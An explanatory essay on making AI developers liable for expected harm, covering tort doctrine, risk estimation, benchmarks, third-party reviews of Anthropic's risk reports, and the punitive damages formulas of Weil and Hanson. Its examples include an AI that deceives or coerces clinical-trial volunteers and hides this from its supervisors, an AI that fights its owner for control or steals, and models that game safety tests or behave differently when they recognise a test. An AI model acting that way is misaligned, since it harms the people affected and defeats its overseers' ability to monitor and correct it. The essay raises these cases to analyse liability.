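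Medical devices also go through government review, so replacing a dangerous one can take years, while a developer can update a chatbot in days. The slowdown could therefore be shorter for AI. And because these studies concern injuries to patients, they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to liability for a disaster.

### Breaking a safety rule and following one

Regulation also affects who wins a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat a company's breach of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens the law required, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep the animals on board.

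California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027. Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to attack power grids. The developer skips the test, and a criminal uses the model to black out a California city. An injured resident could argue that the developer broke SB 53, and a violation would make carelessness much easier to prove. She would still have to show that the test would probably have prevented her injury. If the developer also reported the attack late, that violation would help her less, because a report made after the attack could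 not have prevented it. Parents suing over a chatbot that encouraged their son's suicide would also gain little from SB 53, since the frameworks deal with catastrophes.

Because developers write their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise little. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts also count it against a company if it ignores widely followed industry safety standards. Published frameworks could help a claimant prove that rivals took a precaution the defendant left out.

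Complying with regulations rarely frees a company from liability. Courts normally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. A legislature can change this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over medical devices that passed the FDA's strictest review.

Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices fell after the ruling. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that approvals rose more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. This could mean that patients got useful devices that makers had been afraid to sell, or that makers became less cautious.

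The case for similar protection is weaker under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither requires a regulator to approve a model before release. A developer that could escape liability by following its own framework would have a strong reason to write one that is easy to follow.

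## Whether courts can measure expected harm

A jury can use a developer's violation of a safety rule as evidence that the developer was careless. Charging the developer for expected harm is harder, because it requires an estimate of the probability and size of every harm its system might cause. Courts already weigh probabilities against costs, but they seldom have to calculate the total expected harm.

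### Comparing risks and adding them up

The Hand formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, then hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He compared the burden of keeping someone aboard with the chance that the barge would break away and the harm it would then do. Without putting a number on any of the three, he concluded that the attendant should have been aboard during working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, he wrote that the burden of care was the only part of the formula anyone could ever estimate in numbers, and that often even this was impossible.

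Judges can weigh a precaution's cost against the harm it prevents without figures, because the comparison often comes out the same way over a wide range of guesses. In Ramakrishnan's example, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under the Hand formula, each step up is worth taking, since even the last one prevents $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million.

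If every probability in that example is five times too high, the last step still prevents $160 million of expected harm at a cost of $150 million, so a court would reach the same verdict. But the developer's expected harm before it buys any programme falls from $4 billion to $800 million, and its bill at a liability rate of 1 would fall by the same amount.

The risk-utility test is also a comparison. In the earlier chatbot case, a safeguard costing $4 million a year prevented $6 million of harm, so the design without it was defective. The jurors needed figures only for the ten injuries a year that followed conversations about suicide. They could ignore the other 90 injuries and the disaster, but a liability rate has to include both.

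### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

Courts can estimate the total expected harm from ordinary injuries. If the model in the running example injures an average of 100 people a year, the yearly count will vary by chance but fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. A charge based on one year's count would therefore usually be within 20% of the right figure, and a few more years of data would reduce the error. Car insurers set premiums from similar records.

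Claims records alone would mislead a court, though, because they would show only the 25 victims who recovered damages. If one victim in four recovers damages, the model injured 100 people, and the expected harm from ordinary injuries is $100 million. If one in ten does, it injured 250 people, and the expected harm is $250 million. Hospital records and the developer's own logs could help the court estimate the total number of victims. Claims records also go out of date faster for AI models than for cars, because a developer may replace its model several times before the first claims reach judgment.

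The charge depends almost entirely on the probability of a disaster, but there is no record of disasters from which to estimate it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, a decade will pass without one 99% of the time. If it is 1 in 100, a decade will still pass without one about 90% of the time, so ten years without a disaster are little help in telling which figure is right. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

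| Chance of the disaster each year | Expected harm from the disaster | Expected harm from ordinary injuries | Total charge at a liability rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $100 million | $5.1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $100 million | $600 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $100 million | $105 million |

A negligence court could decide the case with much less information. The $60 million testing programme cuts all harm by a third, so it is worth its cost if total expected harm is more than $180 million, which requires the chance of a disaster to be above about 1 in 6,250. Two experts who put that chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would disagree by $4.5 billion about the charge but agree that the developer should have tested. An expert who put it at 1 in 100,000 would say the testing wasn't worth its cost, so even this simple comparison can fail to settle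 the question if the estimates are far enough apart.

When accidents are too rare to count, engineers often break a disaster into steps and multiply the chances of each. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-10 chance that a capable criminal tries to use the model for an attack, a 1-in-10 chance that the safeguards then fail, and a 1-in-10 chance that the attack then succeeds. The estimated chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per year. This is more useful than a single guess at the total, because evidence can improve the estimate for each step separately. But the errors multiply too. If the true chance at every step is 3 in 10, disaster is 27 times as likely as estimated.

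### From a test score to a sum of money

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked attempt to turn a safety test into a legal cost. The paper reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. About four-fifths of them mainly report how often a model passes or fails. A court cannot learn from those rates how often people will make requests like the ones tested, or how much damage a failure will do.

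The worked example concerns copyright and starts from a result on the HarmBench benchmark. Researchers put requests for copyrighted text inside prompts that users had written to bypass chatbots' safeguards, and GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, produced the text 0.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues then add the other inputs.

| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 3.65 million | A platform with 1,000 daily users who each make ten queries |
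| Share that try to trick the model | About 1% | WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations |
| Share of tricks that work | 0.6% | HarmBench |
| Share of infringements that lead to a claim | About 0.2% | 3,944 federal copyright suits a year, against roughly 2 million takedown notices |
| Typical award | $31,591 | 202 American awards from 2011 to 2020 |

The platform receives 36,500 attempts a year, and about 219 of them succeed. Fewer than one success every two years leads to a claim, and the expected liability is about $13,800 a year. The paper rounds each input to roughly a power of ten and gets $10,000. With a million daily users instead of a thousand, the same method gives about $14 million.

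Yu and colleagues call the result illustrative and warn against using it as a prediction. They have no reliable figure for the share of tricks that concern copyright, so they use the figure for all tricks. That is probably too high, since many users want something else, but it also leaves out people who simply ask for a paywalled article.

Using a typical award understates expected liability. The $31,591 figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which puts it near the middle of the range of awards. Expected harm depends on the ordinary average, which a few very large awards pull upwards. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is about $400,000, which makes the expected liability about 13 times larger. Any calculation that uses typical harm in place of average harm will make the same mistake, and the error will be largest for the rare, very large harms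 that a liability rate is supposed to cover.

The calculation also measures what the platform would pay, not the harm it does. The 0.2% share of infringements that lead to a claim works like an effective liability rate. At a liability rate of 1, the platform would pay for all 219 infringements, or about $6.9 million a year at the same award. Even that would measure harm only roughly, because American copyright law lets courts award damages without proof of the owner's loss.

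For physical injury, the missing step is how a bad answer affects what the user does next. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a good standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A court setting a liability rate would want to adjust for use in this way. Yu and colleagues warn, however, that their figures do not estimate how many teenagers come to harm.

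None of this applies easily to a disaster. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for known dangers with prepared prompts, and only two test for unforeseen ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that multiplying probabilities may suit AI badly because its failures come from complicated interactions between people and systems. They answer that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat such estimates as approximate and use them to compare risks. This is a good reason for a safety team to make the calculation but a weaker reason for a court to base liability on it, because a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten can still rank two dangers correctly but can't tell the court how much a company should owe.

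### Whether outsiders can check a developer's estimate

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so a court might start with their own estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses a question close to the one a court would face. It claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It also describes various dangers as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In the running example, "low" could mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, a difference of $495 million a year.

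Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tested whether outsiders could confirm that judgement. They work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

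The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it removed nothing. Even so, it gives a fair idea of what a court could expect. Informed outsiders could say whether they agreed with "low" and explain which evidence was weak. That would help a jury in a negligence case decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough, but a court could not use it to choose a row of the table. Because the reassurance came mostly from the models' limits, an estimate based on it could go out of date with the next release.

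METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI could speed up research dangerously, show how much can depend on wording. Anthropic called this risk very low in February, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

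METR had much deeper access for that second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. A court could handle secrecy better, since judges can let the other side's lawyers and experts see confidential documents without making them public. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

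### Reasons to distort an estimate, or not to make one

Each side would hire experts to dispute the chance of disaster. At a liability rate of 1, a study that raised the accepted chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would add $4.5 billion a year to the developer's bill. The developer would want to discredit that study, and anyone entitled to the money would want to promote it. Parties also fight over expert evidence in ordinary lawsuits, but there the court has an actual injury to explain. When the disaster hasn't happened, an expert can be wrong about its probability by a factor of 100 for a whole career without any event exposing the error.

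The developer may also decide not to investigate its product's dangers, as Ramakrishnan fears. A company can cite its investigations as proof of care, but the same records may help a claimant prove that the product injured her and that the company knew about the danger. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same temptation to avoid investigating. In many older industries, regulators counter this by requiring tests, reports or recalls. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is probably stronger in AI because no comparable regime exists.

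He doubts that strict liability would solve this. Evidence of bad conduct would still bring punitive damages and tend to raise awards for pain and suffering. Evidence about causation would become more dangerous to the company, because a claimant who proved causation would no longer have to prove carelessness.

A charge for estimated risk could make matters worse. Under ordinary liability, a developer that ignores a flaw still has to pay some of the people it injures, so the developer has some reason to find and fix the flaw. Under a charge for estimated risk, the developer pays for a danger only once the estimate includes it. A developer whose accepted risk estimate is 1 in 1,000 gains nothing by discovering that the true risk is 1 in 100, unless it can fix the problem before anyone else finds out. But it gains a great deal from evidence that the true risk is 1 in 100,000, so it will pay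 for research that looks likely to produce that evidence.

Scores on alignment tests can also improve without the danger falling. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to do well on these tests. A charge based on the tests would give companies another reason to train models to do well on them.

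### Required tests, neutral experts and default figures

The simplest answer to deliberate ignorance is to require the tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency can already make chemical companies test substances and report the results, and a legislature could give an agency the same power over frontier models. It could also require developers to hand over every result, so that they couldn't run ten tests and publish only the best result. This would work well for dangers that people know how to test for. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but the result won't show how many people would try to use them. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limits of the evidence in its risk report.

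Neutral experts would reduce the distortion. American federal judges can appoint their own experts, although they rarely do. AI companies have also started to give outsiders access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, that METR will publish its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess.

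Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are fair objections to an evaluator that a company invites in. A court-appointed expert would be in a stronger position, because the developer could not end the appointment.

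The harder problem is that independent evaluators would still need a method for estimating the risk. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An American court could therefore reject such estimates. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges must keep out expert evidence if the method behind it is unreliable, and they may ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Nobody could answer those questions about an estimate of 1 in 1,000. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it, which might eventually produce a method that courts would accept.

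A legislature could set the figure for expected harm itself instead of leaving it to be argued in court. Congress did something similar for copyright, where an owner can usually claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed without proving any loss. A statute could likewise require courts to presume that every model above a certain level of capability has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, unless the developer proves otherwise.

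This would give developers a reason to investigate. A developer that could prove a chance of 1 in 10,000 would save $450 million a year. But a developer that found a chance of 1 in 100 would not disclose it and would pay the default, so the rule would work best with a high default and a duty to disclose all tests. Yu and colleagues suggest adding safety margins to benchmark results, as engineers do when they build a bridge stronger than it needs to be. Unlike a margin in a bridge, a margin here makes the developer pay for harm that its model isn't expected to cause, and it may keep a useful model off the market.

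The default would also have to fall when a developer made its model safer, even if the developer couldn't prove by how much. The statute could list discounts for particular safeguards, but then officials would need the knowledge that Weil says they lack.

A default could still be badly wrong. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100, a developer charged the default of $600 million would pay about 12% of its expected harm, little more than the roughly 10% it would pay under existing law. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, it would pay nearly six times its expected harm.

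## Whether damages can be set by risk instead of by the harm done

Even with a reliable estimate of the risk, a court would still need a legal ground for making the developer pay for it. Tort law compensates people for injuries, and American courts have mostly rejected claims from people who were only exposed to a risk.

### Claims for risk alone

In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railroad pipefitter with no symptoms sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of extra medical check-ups, after spending about an hour of each working day for three years removing asbestos insulation. His experts put his added risk of dying from a related disease at between 1% and 5%, and the railroad admitted negligence. The US Supreme Court held that he could not recover for distress unless he developed symptoms, and it refused to award the cost of check-ups as a lump sum.

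American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a 3% risk of death is an expected loss of $300,000. But in the opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed to an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and warned that paying all of them for worrying might leave less money for those who later fell ill. The case concerned a federal statute for railroad workers, but a Department of Justice brief cites courts in Georgia, Texas and Alabama that relied on the decision in state-law claims. Some state courts do award the cost of check-ups to people who aren't yet ill, but that sum depends on the price of the check-ups, not the size of the risk.

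A later case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), makes it even harder to recover damages for risk in federal court. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had marked 8,185 consumers as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period at issue. A jury awarded each of the 8,185 more than $7,000. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages, because a risk that has not led to harm isn't a concrete injury. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion compares them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

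Kavanaugh added that Congress can't avoid this rule by giving uninjured people a right to sue. State courts set their own rules about who may sue, so a state legislature could try to give uninjured people that right in state court.

Suppose the disaster in the running example, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $500 billion in harm, threatens 100 million people. The expected harm is $500 million a year, or $5 per person. A federal court would dismiss these people's claims for damages, reasoning that they can sue if the disaster happens. That makes sense when the risk comes from an insured driver, but the developer could pay only a tenth of the $500 billion. People at risk can also ask a federal court to order a company to stop, but only if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial, and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year probably doesn't qualify.

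### Using risk to divide a loss

Courts have been more willing to use risk to divide a loss that has already happened. The best-known examples involve DES, a drug that companies sold to prevent miscarriages until regulators banned that use in 1971. It caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. About 300 companies had made it, and the daughters could rarely find out whose pills their mothers had taken, so most would have lost their cases under the ordinary rules.

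The New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989) reviews the solutions that states tried. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court made each company pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 10% of the market would pay 10% of every claim. Over many cases, its payments should roughly equal the harm it caused.

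In *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), Wisconsin's Supreme Court instead made companies pay in proportion to the risk each had created for the particular claimant, with market share as only one kind of evidence of that risk. The New York judges thought this approach the most refined but feared it would have to be argued again in hundreds of cases, so they used shares of the national market. They accepted that these shares would not match the injuries each company had caused in New York. According to LegalFly, they tied liability to the risk each company had created for the public at large. A company remained liable even if it could prove it had not made the claimant's pills.

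Courts use probability differently in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had carelessly failed to detect a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time, so his family could not show that proper care would probably have saved him. Massachusetts' highest court treated the lost chance as the injury. It upheld an award of $328,125, which was 37.5% of the $875,000 the jury had set for the death.

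The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, went further in *Barker v. Corus* (2006) and made an employer pay only for its share of the risk. A man had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after breathing the dust while working for two employers and for himself. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the tumour. One of the employers had gone out of business, so the man's widow could not recover its share. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within three months and let victims collect in full from any one negligent employer.

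English courts still apply the proportional rule to some other diseases. In a 2016 lung cancer case, *Heneghan v. Manchester Dry Docks*, six employers accounted for 35.2% of a man's exposure to asbestos, and together they paid that share of the £175,000 loss, or £61,600.

| Case | What determines each defendant's share of the loss |
|---|---|
| *Sindell* | Its share of the market |
| *Collins* | The risk it created for the claimant |
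| *Hymowitz* | Its share of the national market, as a measure of the risk it created for the public |
| *Matsuyama* | The reduction in the patient's chance of survival |
| *Barker* | Its share of the exposure that created the risk |

In all five cases, somebody had already fallen ill or died.

### Whether these rules could cover AI models

Courts have applied market-share liability to very few products because they have insisted that the products be interchangeable, according to *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron 2004). AI models differ from company to company, whereas every DES pill was chemically identical. In *Brenner v. American Cyanamid* (1999), a New York appeals court refused to extend market-share liability to lead paint. LexPlug's summary gives several reasons, including that paints contained different amounts of lead and that property owners controlled part of the danger.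 Both reasons apply to AI, since models have different safeguards and the businesses that build apps on them control part of the risk.

Wisconsin's approach suits AI better. Suppose a criminal used one of three openly released models to plan an attack that caused $190 million in damage, and nobody can tell which model it was. Model A has 70% of users, B has 20% and C has 10%, but C helps with such attacks ten times as often per user as the others.

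| Model | Payment by market share | Payment by risk created |
|---|---|---|
| A | $133 million | $70 million |
| B | $38 million | $20 million |
| C | $19 million | $100 million |

Dividing the loss by market share would give C's developer a small share because C has few users, even though its safeguards are weak. Dividing it by risk requires only comparing the models. A safety test might show that C is ten times as likely to help with an attack, even if the test can't measure the chance of an attack. Rostron likewise proposes proportional shares for products with different levels of risk.

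The claimant would still have to show that each developer had sold a defective model or been careless. The rule would matter mainly for downloaded models, because developers have no logs of their use.

*Matsuyama* could make a bigger difference to ordinary injuries. In the earlier chatbot example, the developer had no financial reason to install a $3 million safeguard that would have prevented four of ten suicides, because no family could show more than a 40% chance that it would have helped. If each of the ten families recovered 40% of a $1 million loss, the developer would owe $4 million, which equals the harm the safeguard would have prevented and is more than the safeguard costs. The Massachusetts court limited its rule to medical malpractice, so the easiest extension would probably be to chatbots that give medical advice.

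Even a broad version of these rules would not raise the effective liability rate much. If all 75 uncompensated victims in the running example recovered 40% of their losses, the developer would pay another $30 million a year, and the rate would rise from 12.5% to 17.5%. The payment for the disaster would not change, because the rules only divide losses that have already happened.

### Weil's punitive damages formula

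If a system injures someone in a way that suggests the outcome could have been far worse, Weil wants courts to make the developer pay for that larger risk as well as for the injury. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would apply only after a catastrophe. Anthropic also favoured liability for actual catastrophes in a 2024 letter opposing a California bill as then written. Weil replied that nobody could collect damages from a company whose system had already caused human extinction.

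The formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A claimant's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm that courts could never make the developer pay for directly, because a disaster would bankrupt it or leave no working courts. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that courts could make the developer pay for. Each claimant's fraction of N is C<sub>P</sub> divided by C<sub>T</sub>, so her share is proportional to her loss.

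The last term adjusts that share. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve her expected harm also halve the disaster risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the disaster risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of E<sub>P</sub> over all the ordinary harm.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Jurors also find that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. If all the injuries are equally related to that risk, each claimant collects a hundredth of the $2 billion, or $20 million, on top of her $100,000.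 Weil acknowledges that an extra award of 200 times the loss would be hard to obtain under current doctrine.

In the running example, the developer already expects to pay $50 million of the disaster's $500 million expected harm, so N is the remaining $450 million. Ordinary injuries total $100 million, so under a literal reading of the formula, a claimant with a $1 million loss gets a hundredth of N, or $4.5 million. But only 25 of the 100 victims recover anything, so the developer pays $112.5 million instead of $450 million. To collect all of N, the court would have to divide it among those 25, at $18 million each.

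The $22 million award calculated earlier therefore consists of $1 million for the claimant's own loss, $18 million for the disaster, and $3 million from the usual multiplier for victims who never collect.

The adjustment for related precautions can greatly change individual awards. Suppose five of the 25 claimants were harmed by an agent that deceived its operators, and precautions against such deception would reduce the disaster risk just as much, so their figure is 1. The other 20 were harmed by ordinary factual errors, and their figure is 0.2. The average is 0.36. The first five would collect $50 million each for the disaster and the other 20 would collect $10 million each, so the total would still be $450 million.

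Weil's formula also corrects the uneven incentives of the fixed multiplier of 22. Under the formula, halving the chance of disaster would reduce N to $225 million and the developer's expected direct payment to $25 million. The developer would save $250 million a year, equal to the expected harm avoided. Preventing half the ordinary injuries would not reduce its punitive bill, because the remaining claimants would share the same N.

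But the formula compares injuries only with each other. Even if all of them had almost nothing to do with the disaster, the developer would still owe the full $450 million, and jurors would be awarding damages for the disaster in cases that provided little evidence about it.

N is the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the system, given what it knew or should have known. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says jurors can use the accident to help work out what the developer should have known, but shouldn't treat a surprise as if it had been obvious. Their estimates could be rough as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

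Jurors would also need to value the disaster. In almost every state, a claim over someone's death does not cover what life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would value a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive to claim a loss. Weil doubts that courts would go that far but would like legislatures to change the rule. At $10 million a life, a 1-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion, more than the $50 billion the developer in the running example has.

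Weil suggests sending part of the damages to an AI safety fund instead of giving them all to the claimants. The idea has some precedent, since Georgia takes 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases.

### Hanson's simpler formula

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already suggested a way to charge more for near misses. His *Foom Liability* deals with "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Because this requires many unusual things to happen together, he expects there to be many more near misses than disasters. He would impose strict liability for AI harm and set the damages by

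D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a fixed number above one. Here N is not a sum of money but the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
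- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. An agent breaks into a company and does $10,000 of damage, and four conditions contributed to the incident. The damages are ($1 million + $10,000) × 2⁴, or about $16 million. Because M is a fixed sum, even a near miss that does almost no harm is expensive.

In the clinical trial, H is $10 million. If three conditions contributed, damages would be $88 million, far below the roughly $2 billion under Weil's formula. Raising F from 2 to about 5.7 would make the two amounts match. Jurors would not have to estimate the chance of disaster, but whoever chose F would have to decide how severely to charge for it. The formula with F also doesn't ensure that payments add up to the expected harm.

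Weil says Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that Hanson's formula arbitrarily counts all its conditions equally, and that some of them, such as whether a system is improving itself, are matters of degree. Weil's own formula aims at the right total but depends on figures that are hard to estimate. He would welcome a simpler formula that approximated it, which a legislature could make binding. For a first statute, something like Hanson's formula may be more practical, because a developer could predict roughly what a given kind of accident would cost.

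### American limits on punitive damages

Courts normally award punitive damages only against a defendant that acted maliciously or recklessly. A developer that tested its model properly would not owe them, even if strict liability made it pay for an injury the model caused. Weil argues that the requirement makes no sense if the purpose is deterrence, because ordinary damages can be too low whether or not anyone was reckless. But he thinks courts are unlikely to drop it, and points out that they have not adopted a similar argument by Polinsky and Shavell.

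Many states also limit punitive damages. *Punitive Damages: From Myth to Theory*, an older law review article, counts nineteen that had reduced them through caps and ratios. Virginia allows at most $350,000, and Florida ordinarily allows up to three times the compensatory award or $500,000, whichever is more.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. Ira Gore bought a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it without telling him. A jury put his loss at $4,000. According to FindLaw, his lawyer had identified about 1,000 other repainted cars, and the jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, or $4,000 for each. Alabama's Supreme Court cut the award to $2 million, but in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the US Supreme Court held that even this was grossly excessive. Thompson Coe's *Constitutional Limits of Punitive Damages Awards* lists three factors courts must now consider: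 how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the penalties for similar misconduct.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It warned that few awards "exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional (quoted on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship). It added that 1 to 1 might be the limit when the compensation is already substantial. Appeals courts must also review the size of a punitive award afresh, so an award that a jury accepts could still be struck down. Zubrzycki (2020) traces this requirement to *Cooper v. Leatherman* (2001).

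Total damages of 22 times the harm mean a 21 to 1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The next table shows how much of the expected harm in the running example the developer would pay under different limits, if all 25 claimants received the maximum and the number of claims stayed the same.

| Punitive damages allowed | Each claimant's total | Developer's total expected payment | Effective liability rate |
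|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 1 | $22 million | $600 million | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | $10 million | $300 million | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | $4 million | $150 million | 25% |
| 1 to 1 | $2 million | $100 million | about 17% |
| $350,000 | $1.35 million | about $84 million | about 14% |
| None | $1 million | $75 million | 12.5% |

A ratio above nine is possible. *Gore* allows one when the injury is hard to detect, which is one of the main reasons for a multiplier. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), Judge Posner upheld a ratio of 37 to 1 for two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, who each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. He reasoned partly that a company that often escapes punishment should pay more when it is caught. But courts accept high ratios more readily when losses are small, and each claimant in the running example has lost $1 million.

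Whether a damages award is constitutional depends on its purpose as well as its size. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, although it may consider their injuries when judging how badly the company behaved. In *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards*, Stier suspects that some large verdicts still include money for other victims and wants judges to check for this. In the running example, the $3 million that each claimant collects on behalf of other victims would probably be unconstitutional if a jury awarded it as punishment.

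The $18 million for the disaster looks more promising at first, because *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) lets courts consider harm that could have happened. TXO, an oil and gas company, tried to cheat Alliance out of royalties with a false claim to its property. Alliance lost only $19,000, but the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, partly because the scheme could have cost Alliance millions.

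In *Williams*, however, the Court explained that the potential harm it had considered in *TXO* was harm to the claimant. A $500 billion disaster that struck 100 million people would cost each of them $5,000 on average, even before discounting for its low probability. That is too little to support an $18 million award. *TXO* could support an award that large only if courts also counted the potential harm to everyone else.

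A statute could remove the recklessness requirement and the state caps. Weil thinks it might also meet some of the constitutional objections, because developers would know in advance how much they could owe. They could also dispute the estimate of N in court, whereas Philip Morris could not question smokers who were absent from the trial. These arguments are reasonable, but no court has tested them on an award for a disaster that did not happen. Weil concedes that legislatures almost always reduce liability when they change tort law. He hopes AI will be different, because making companies pay is less drastic than banning their models. Harvard College (2026) lists punitive damages for uninsurable risks among the proposals he was to present there in February.

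### Why many European courts refuse such awards

Many European legal systems treat damages as compensation and leave punishment to the criminal law, which gives defendants stronger protections. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a California judgment of about $750,000, of which $400,000 was punitive. It let the claimant collect all but the punitive part in Germany. The judges objected that punishment belongs to the state, and that punitive awards let a private claimant act as a prosecutor and keep the money.

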